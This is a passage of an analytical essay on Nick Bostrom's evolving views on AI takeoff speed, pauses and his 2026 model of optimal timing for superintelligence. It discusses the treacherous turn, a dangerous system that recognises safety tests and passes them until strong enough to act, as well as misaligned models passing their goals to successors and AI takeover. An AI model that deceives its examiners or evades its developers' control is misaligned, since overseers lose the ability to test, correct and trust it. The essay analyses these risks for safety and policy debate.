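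Ord contrasted the process now under way with one that Yudkowsky used to describe, in which a single program rewrites its own code again and again and reaches superintelligence before any human can step in. The current process at AI companies is a loop involving thousands of people and many AI systems. AI takes over programming and simple experiments first, and may later take over more. People can watch the process and correct it as it goes, which makes it look somewhat safer to Ord.

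He doubts that programming is what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice which problems matter and occasionally invent a new kind of system, and he said that AI had not yet shown these abilities. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose AI does part of the work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed:

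| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A laboratory that has automated half its work goes only twice as fast, however good its AI is at that half, which supports Ord's doubts. The lower rows support Bostrom's view, because going from 90% to 99% automation makes research another ten times faster. Even if AI took over research at a steady rate, progress would still speed up sharply near the end.

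When Wiblin asked whether an explosion would follow if AI could replace human researchers completely, Ord said it was "quite plausible". He added that most people expect progress to flatten off eventually, as systems become too complex to improve easily or approach some basic limit. The important question is whether progress accelerates before then, which depends partly on whether AI research mostly consists of making small changes and keeping whatever works. Existing kinds of AI may be able to do that sort of research, and Ord thought growth could then be really explosive. They may not be able to do the research if it depends on rare ideas, such as the original idea of building a mind from a network of simple units.

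Ord also suspects that a newly built superintelligence would resemble an extraordinarily bright graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still be unfit to run Apple, because it would lack the experience, relationships and trust that a chief executive builds up over decades. He estimated that getting from high intelligence to senior-level competence would take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Whether this delay lengthens the takeoff depends on how takeoff is defined. Bostrom's definition presumably covers running a large company, so by that definition the takeoff would not be complete until the system could do so.

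A speed-up well short of an intelligence explosion would still worry Bostrom. If AI made five years' progress in one, people might never see the smaller failures that would otherwise lead them to make it safer. A model with bad goals might also help design its successor and pass those goals on.

Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and would at least double the pace of science. His median date for it is 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months. His position is closer to Bostrom's than it sounds, since both men think a sudden change is possible and have said a longer wait is more likely. Unlike Bostrom, Ord has also said that an intelligence explosion probably won't happen.

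### Progress so far

For several years language models improved in large but fairly regular steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the best models of 2019 as barely coherent. By early 2023 the best models could answer questions fluently and had more general knowledge than any living person, but they did little better than guessing on science questions that required a lot of reasoning. Two years later they outscored experts with doctorates on those questions. The change would look sudden to someone who saw only the models of 2019 and 2025, but people who used each new model saw an improvement every few months.

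By 2025 METR had also found that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every six months. This trend comes up in Kokotajlo's interview with Rodriguez. At that rate, AI would take about three years and eight months to go from one-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, or roughly a month's work. The trend is a straight line on a chart where each doubling is an equal step up, and an intelligence explosion would bend that line upwards.

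AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Bostrom expected this process to drive a takeoff, but it isn't clear how close it has come to his crossover, the point past which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself. Lines of code are a poor measure of effort. If AI writes 90% of a program in an afternoon, but a researcher spent three weeks deciding what the program should test, most of the effort was still human.

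In an explosion, the rate of AI progress would keep rising, and each increase would come sooner than the last. Even a clear change of pace wouldn't by itself be an explosion. If progress became several times faster and then stayed at that rate for five years, much of the world might be unrecognisable by the end, but the improvements would not be speeding up further improvement.

### Telling a moderate takeoff from a fast one

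Several observations would help to show which kind of takeoff was under way:

| What to watch | Moderate takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | Speeds up, then settles | Keeps speeding up, at shorter and shorter intervals |
| Making a better version | Still takes weeks or months of training | Takes hours, with little or no retraining |
| Research without human staff | Slows down noticeably | Hardly slows down |
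| Gains from single ideas | Mostly threefold or less | Occasionally a thousandfold |
| Time spent near the human level | Months or years | Days at most |

The time needed to make a better version may be the most useful of these to watch. If each model takes three months to train and superintelligence is ten generations away, the takeoff will last at least two and a half years. For a takeoff to last only days, AI would have to improve in some other way, such as by rewriting the software around a finished model or learning continuously as it works. If companies reported very large gains from such changes, a fast takeoff would seem much more likely than it does now.

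A company could test the effect of human staff directly by letting its AI systems run a research programme alone for a month and comparing the results with those of a mixed team. If the AI systems did nearly as well, the human share of the work would no longer be holding them back, and the last rows of the arithmetic above would start to apply.

A year of AI that everybody accepts as human-level, with no superintelligence by the end of it, would refute the fast scenario, but no comparable evidence could confirm it in advance. If Bostrom is right that one insight might be enough, progress could look moderate in every row of the table until somebody has the insight. Anyone who plans to pause at the human level and test the system there is relying on a moderate takeoff, and if takeoff is fast, they would find out only after the chance to pause had passed.

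## Whether one project still decides everything at one moment

In 2014 Bostrom thought a single project might decide the world's future, and its builders would have to get the AI's goals right at the first attempt. He now describes several developers racing a few months apart. He also talks more about learning along the way, and in 2026 he suggested that whoever builds AGI should be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He still thinks people might be unable to reverse the last step.

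### One attempt, with adjustments before it

In late 2023, Read asked Bostrom about building an ethical code into AI. Bostrom answered that developers first need a way to point a system at any goal at all. He said the method has to keep working after the system becomes smarter than they are, when they may no longer understand what it is doing or why, and added that "we might need to get that right on the first try."

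The word "might" makes this weaker than the claim in the book. One hedge in a live answer is little evidence that his view has changed. But he also spoke hopefully about testing new systems before release, and pointed out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about half a year before the public did.

In his 2025 interview with Adam Ford, Bostrom said that people will have to feel their way through the transition and adjust as they go. This is consistent with the remark about a single attempt if the two remarks concern different stages. Developers can repeatedly test and revise a method for controlling AI systems weaker than people, but it still has to work the first time it is used on a stronger system. It may fail then if the stronger system behaves differently, and nobody can check this directly until such a system exists.

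The two remarks do conflict if AI leaps from well below the human level to far above it, because developers would then have no similar system to practise on. Bostrom hasn't ruled out such a leap, so his advice to adjust along the way doesn't cover every future he considers possible.

He has also softened his view of what failure would mean. In 2014 he called catastrophe a plausible default outcome. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that it is "far from certain" that everyone would die if somebody deployed a misaligned superintelligence. But even if people survived, they might not be able to try again, because they could be living under a machine they had no way to correct.

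### Several developers, a few months apart

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and puts any lead at "a small number of months". According to Shortform's summary, he told Joe Rogan in July 2026 that the United States leads and China is its main competitor. He doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible under such commercial and national pressure.

By the reasoning of the 2014 book, a lead of a few months could still be decisive. The book gives the example of a twelve-month takeoff with the crossover at month nine. A leader with a three-month head start finishes the takeoff just as its rival reaches the crossover. If the head start is only one month, the rival has already had two months of the rapid growth that follows the crossover, and the outcome is much harder to predict.

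The 2026 paper's models do not include decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's old term for a lead big enough to take over the world. The closest he comes is a footnote, where he worries that "a single dominant actor" might put off superintelligence forever. His emphasis has changed, but he has not said that a decisive lead is impossible or unlikely.

He has also described another way for one actor to end up in charge. He told Read that governments have long been able to collect people's messages but could make little use of them, because an analyst had to read them. AI could estimate what every citizen thinks of the leader and write persuasion tailored to each one. A sufficiently powerful regime might then make itself "immune to overthrow". This requires neither superintelligence nor a technological lead over other countries, so a government could lock in its power before any takeoff began.

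### Shares in whoever wins

Bostrom's main proposal about ownership would make it matter less who develops AGI first. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a 2025 working paper, he suggested that one or more private companies develop AGI and that investors worldwide be encouraged to buy shares in them. Governments would set a framework for responsible development, and countries could add international agreements where possible.

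He compared this with three better-known models: a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, a joint laboratory like CERN, which European states set up for particle physics, and an international consortium like Intelsat, which ran communications satellites. He called his own model very imperfect but thought it more practical, especially if AGI is coming soon, because the companies already exist and investors don't need a treaty to buy shares. A pension fund that held 0.1% of a company worth $100 trillion would have $100 billion, so a country whose citizens owned such funds would have less reason to sabotage the leading company or race recklessly against it.

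The words "one or more" show that he was not counting on several developers finishing together. But the proposal is also hard to reconcile with the 2014 scenario because shareholders rely on courts to enforce their claims, and a company whose AI could overpower governments could ignore its shareholders too. The proposal works only if states stay strong enough to hold the winner to company law, or if the winner chooses to obey it. People with no savings would also depend on their governments to buy shares or collect taxes for them.

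### Surgery or Russian roulette

The 2026 paper is about timing. As Bostrom explained to Levy, he considers what would be best for "the currently existing human population", including Levy's family and people in Bangladesh. This standpoint, which philosophers call person-affecting, gives no weight to people who might be born later. Bostrom also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

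Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to an operation that might kill a heart patient who would otherwise die within months. Doing nothing also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day.

The first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

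**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40**

which means that *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. At a 90% risk of extinction, people could still expect 140 years on average. At 98% they could expect 28, and would do better to abstain.

Newspapers reported the 1,400-year figure more readily than the inequality. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the figure in its headline, though it added that the estimate was theoretical. In the paper, the figure is an assumed average for what medicine could achieve. If the yearly risk of death were constant, half of all people would die within 970 years.

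The 97% depends heavily on that assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, the 40 years shrink to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 to about 33. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 50%, and saw no prospect of reducing it, would therefore launch at once under the simple model but never under the discounted one.

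### How long to wait for safer AI

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of launching today and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

***t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]**

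years, or immediately if this comes out at zero or less.

If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. Waiting is worthwhile in the first year because the risk falls by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. By the tenth year the risk is down to about 19%. Another year of research would cut it by only two points, and deaths from other causes would roughly cancel that gain.

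Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch | Never |
| 1% | Launch | Launch | Launch | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

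The longest waits are in the middle rows, because if research achieves nothing, waiting only means more people die, and if it works very quickly, it is soon finished. Discounting lengthens many of the delays, while assuming that life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer shortens them.

The best date also differs from person to person. Rearranging the formula shows that someone should want the launch as soon as the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this threshold is 48% for someone with ten years left to live and 13% for someone with sixty. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch. He therefore argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date.

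### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The formula assumes that AGI is ready to launch and that research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a model with two phases. Phase 1 runs from today until somebody has AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment.

He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then study an actual AGI, look for ways it fails, and get its help with the research, instead of guessing what it will be like. He calls this a "safety windfall". He assumes in his examples that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

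These rates cut the risk nearly in half within sixteen months, for example from 50% to 26%. At the 5% rate, the next five years reduce it only to 20%. Under most of his assumptions, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years.

If the decision-maker can also speed up Phase 1, it is often best to do so. Suppose AGI would ordinarily take 20 years, and the risk is 20% today and would fall by 5% a year in the meantime. The best plan is to build AGI now, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this in the paper's conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

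The exact lengths of the pauses are not very reliable, because many of the optimal waits in his tables (3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years) fall exactly where he made research slow down. He has shown that a short pause is worthwhile if there is a short period of rapid learning, but he assumes that there will be such a period and how long it would last. The advice to hurry applies only to optimists and moderate pessimists. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away by default and the risk today is 80%, developers don't accelerate at all and launch 2.2 years later than they otherwise would.

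### Whether developers could stop

The two-phase plan can work only if developers can recognise AGI when they reach it and keep the system short of superintelligence while they study it. In 2014 Bostrom thought the time between human-level AI and superintelligence might be minutes, which would leave no time for this pause.

If developers could not halt the process, a takeoff's length would be all the time they had for safety work. Bostrom's own rates of progress show how much that matters:

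| Time available after AGI | Risk that started at 50% |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 49.5% |
| 1 month | 45% |
| 3.6 months | 35% |
| 1 year | 28% |
| 5 years | 22% |

Even with Bostrom's generous assumption about the first few months, a takeoff lasting days barely reduces the danger. A takeoff lasting a year allows most of the reduction, and extending it from one year to five adds much less.

Speed matters less if developers can halt the process. If progress requires a new training run every few months, a company can stop by not starting the next one, and the pause can last as long as its managers and rivals allow. A finished system that improves itself while it runs is much harder to stop. Its developers would have to notice the improvement within hours, and they would probably have to decide in advance how to respond. Bostrom's plan is therefore compatible with a potentially fast takeoff, as long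 as people can keep the takeoff from starting.

AGI may also be hard to recognise. Bostrom doesn't define it in the paper because, he says, the argument doesn't depend on exactly where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. That is fair for the mathematics, but a company following his advice would need to know when to slow down. Its staff could argue for years about whether they had reached AGI, and those who most wanted to continue could insist that it was still some way off.

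He also concedes in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch. Superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and deployments, spread over many companies, as it becomes part of the economy. He says the same considerations should still apply, and some of them do, since each company could release each new system more slowly. But a failure in one system might then be small enough to repair, whereas the model doesn't allow for repair after its single launch. One company's pause also wouldn't stop the others. The footnote departs further from the 2014 scenario than anything in the models, which still assume that a single launch decides the outcome.

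### Tests that a dangerous system could pass

One version of the two-phase model includes safety tests. Developers don't know how dangerous their AGI is, and consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. They test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing each test equals its actual risk of causing catastrophe at the time. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the results, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk.

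This is hard to reconcile with the treacherous turn, Bostrom's 2014 argument that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough not to. If a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 80% or 5%, then, ignoring any safety work between tests, passing twice lowers the probability that it is the dangerous kind from 50% to 4%. But if a dangerous system recognises tests and passes them as often as a safe one, the probability stays at 50% however many tests it passes, and the developers would become more confident for no good reason.

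Bostrom presumably remembers the argument. He says the value of testing depends on the quality of the tests, and he expects researchers to work on the system itself as well as watch its behaviour. If they could read a system's intentions from its inner workings, they wouldn't have to rely on good behaviour as their only evidence. But the model's numbers hold only for systems that don't try to deceive their examiners, the kind that worried him least in 2014.

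### Objections from readers

In February 2026, Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, with a note advising readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had also planned to analyze which timing would be best for humanity's long-term survival, but had set that aside for later work "which might never get done". That analysis could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. As he says in the paper, he argued in 2003 that from an impersonal standpoint, one that counts future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

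On his own website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. He toned this down to "becomes plausible" for readers on LessWrong.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. He expected people to quote the paper as vague support for going faster, whatever caveats it contained. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the standpoint was correct, or that it was "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. He also said that the paper discusses people's concern for their children, which favours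 waiting, and that concern for their parents favours hurrying. He agreed that Kulveit's prediction about how people would use the paper was plausible, and said he had no particular talent for staying on message.

Another reader was harsher and called the standpoint "deeply sociopathic". This reader argued that any earlier generation that followed it would have gambled the whole human future on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that the restriction to existing people was in the paper's title. He added that real governments care even less about distant generations than his critics suppose, and not very much about living foreigners. The reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

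The reader is right, and a small addition to Bostrom's first model shows how much this matters. Suppose that people now alive also value humanity's survival, at some multiple of the value they would get from their own remaining 40 years, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence.

| Value placed on humanity's survival | Highest acceptable risk | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
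| None | 97% | 44% |
| Equal to one's own remaining life | 94% | 28% |
| 10 times as much | 76% | 7% |
| 100 times as much | 25% | 0.8% |

A moderate concern for humanity barely changes the result without discounting, because 1,400 years outweighs almost everything, but it changes the result a great deal with discounting. In that case, someone who cares ten times as much about the species as about their own remaining years would accept a risk of at most 7%, far below 97%, even if they gave no weight to people not yet born. Bostrom could fairly reply that humanity is not safe without superintelligence either, which would raise these figures somewhat.

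A third objection was that death is not the worst outcome. One reader wrote that if the powerful succeed in making AI obey them, everybody else might live in servitude with no prospect of escape. Some doubted that rulers would want servants once machines did everything better, while others thought cruelty would be enough of a motive. The paper measures outcomes in years of life and gives none a negative value, so a population that lived for 1,400 years under a tyrant would count as a success. Bostrom's concept of existential risk is broader. He told Read that it includes being stuck in a surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow. If such an outcome were as bad as a successful launch is good, each percentage point of its probability would count against launching as much as two percentage points of extinction risk.

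Several readers also asked why people shouldn't pursue longer lives through medicine instead. Bostrom agreed that better longevity treatments would make it worth waiting longer for superintelligence, since fewer people would die in the meantime. In one scenario where the risk is 50%, sharply lower death rates lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. He thought longevity research had been slow so far, but that AI might speed it up before full superintelligence. He saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

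### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the date. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Enforcing a ban might require a control apparatus that outlasts its purpose.

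Another item on his list, a pause on training new models, could turn a moderate takeoff into a fast one. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers will have a lot of accumulated progress to use when it ends. Hardware that improved by 40% a year would be more than five times as good after five years, before counting better algorithms. The world would also have missed the chance to get used to the systems in between.

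How much of this applies depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom compares three cases:

- The leading developer could spend some or all of its lead on extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.
- A government could impose a moratorium. It could last longer, but it might push the work into the military or outlast its usefulness, especially if it grew out of a mass movement against AI.
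- Countries could agree on a prohibition. With good verification this would leave fewer places for dangerous work to continue, and for the same reason it would be the most likely to become permanent.

Here Bostrom treats a lead as time that a careful company can use up, whereas in his 2014 book it was mainly a possible route to world domination. At the rates he uses, a company with a three-month lead could cut a 20% risk to about 15% before its rivals drew level, but it would have given up its advantage. Bostrom doesn't explain why a company would do that if it feared what its rivals would do next. He thinks that the United States and China, if they were level, might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centres were idle.

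Bostrom has worried since at least 2023 that a pause might never end. He told Read that AI might become so stigmatised that the world reached a "permafrost", and that people might decide to wait a thousand years before building it. He thought civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for that long. In the 2026 paper he suggests how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. A swimmer who dreads cold water can decide at every moment to go in a little later. The people in charge of a launch might keep postponing it in the same way, particularly if they were always young and healthy enough to feel no urgency.

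Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent a permanent pause, and he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion. Having many developers therefore makes a useful pause hard to arrange and a permanent one unlikely, while a single authority makes both easier.

### Slowing down before the harbour

By the summer of 2026 Bostrom was recommending a slowdown fairly directly. Shortform reports that he told Rogan that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make the outcome vastly safer. In November 2026 he supported "pacing the frontier", a proposal to slow the development of the most advanced AI without stopping it.

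Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, had argued for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He said that progress would still seem fast after the slowdown.

This looks like the opposite of "swift to harbor", since it means slowing progress before AGI as well as after it. Bostrom could support both if he thought developers were already close to the stage where a pause does the most good, or if he now thought the risk was so high that hurrying was no longer the best choice under his own models. He might also have given weight to future generations, whom the paper leaves out.

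How much a slowdown reduces risk depends heavily on when it happens. At the rates in Bostrom's two-phase model, an extra year before AGI cuts a 20% risk to 18% or 19%, while the first year after AGI cuts it to about 11%. If a year of slowdown made governments or companies unwilling to pause again later, it could increase the risk overall.
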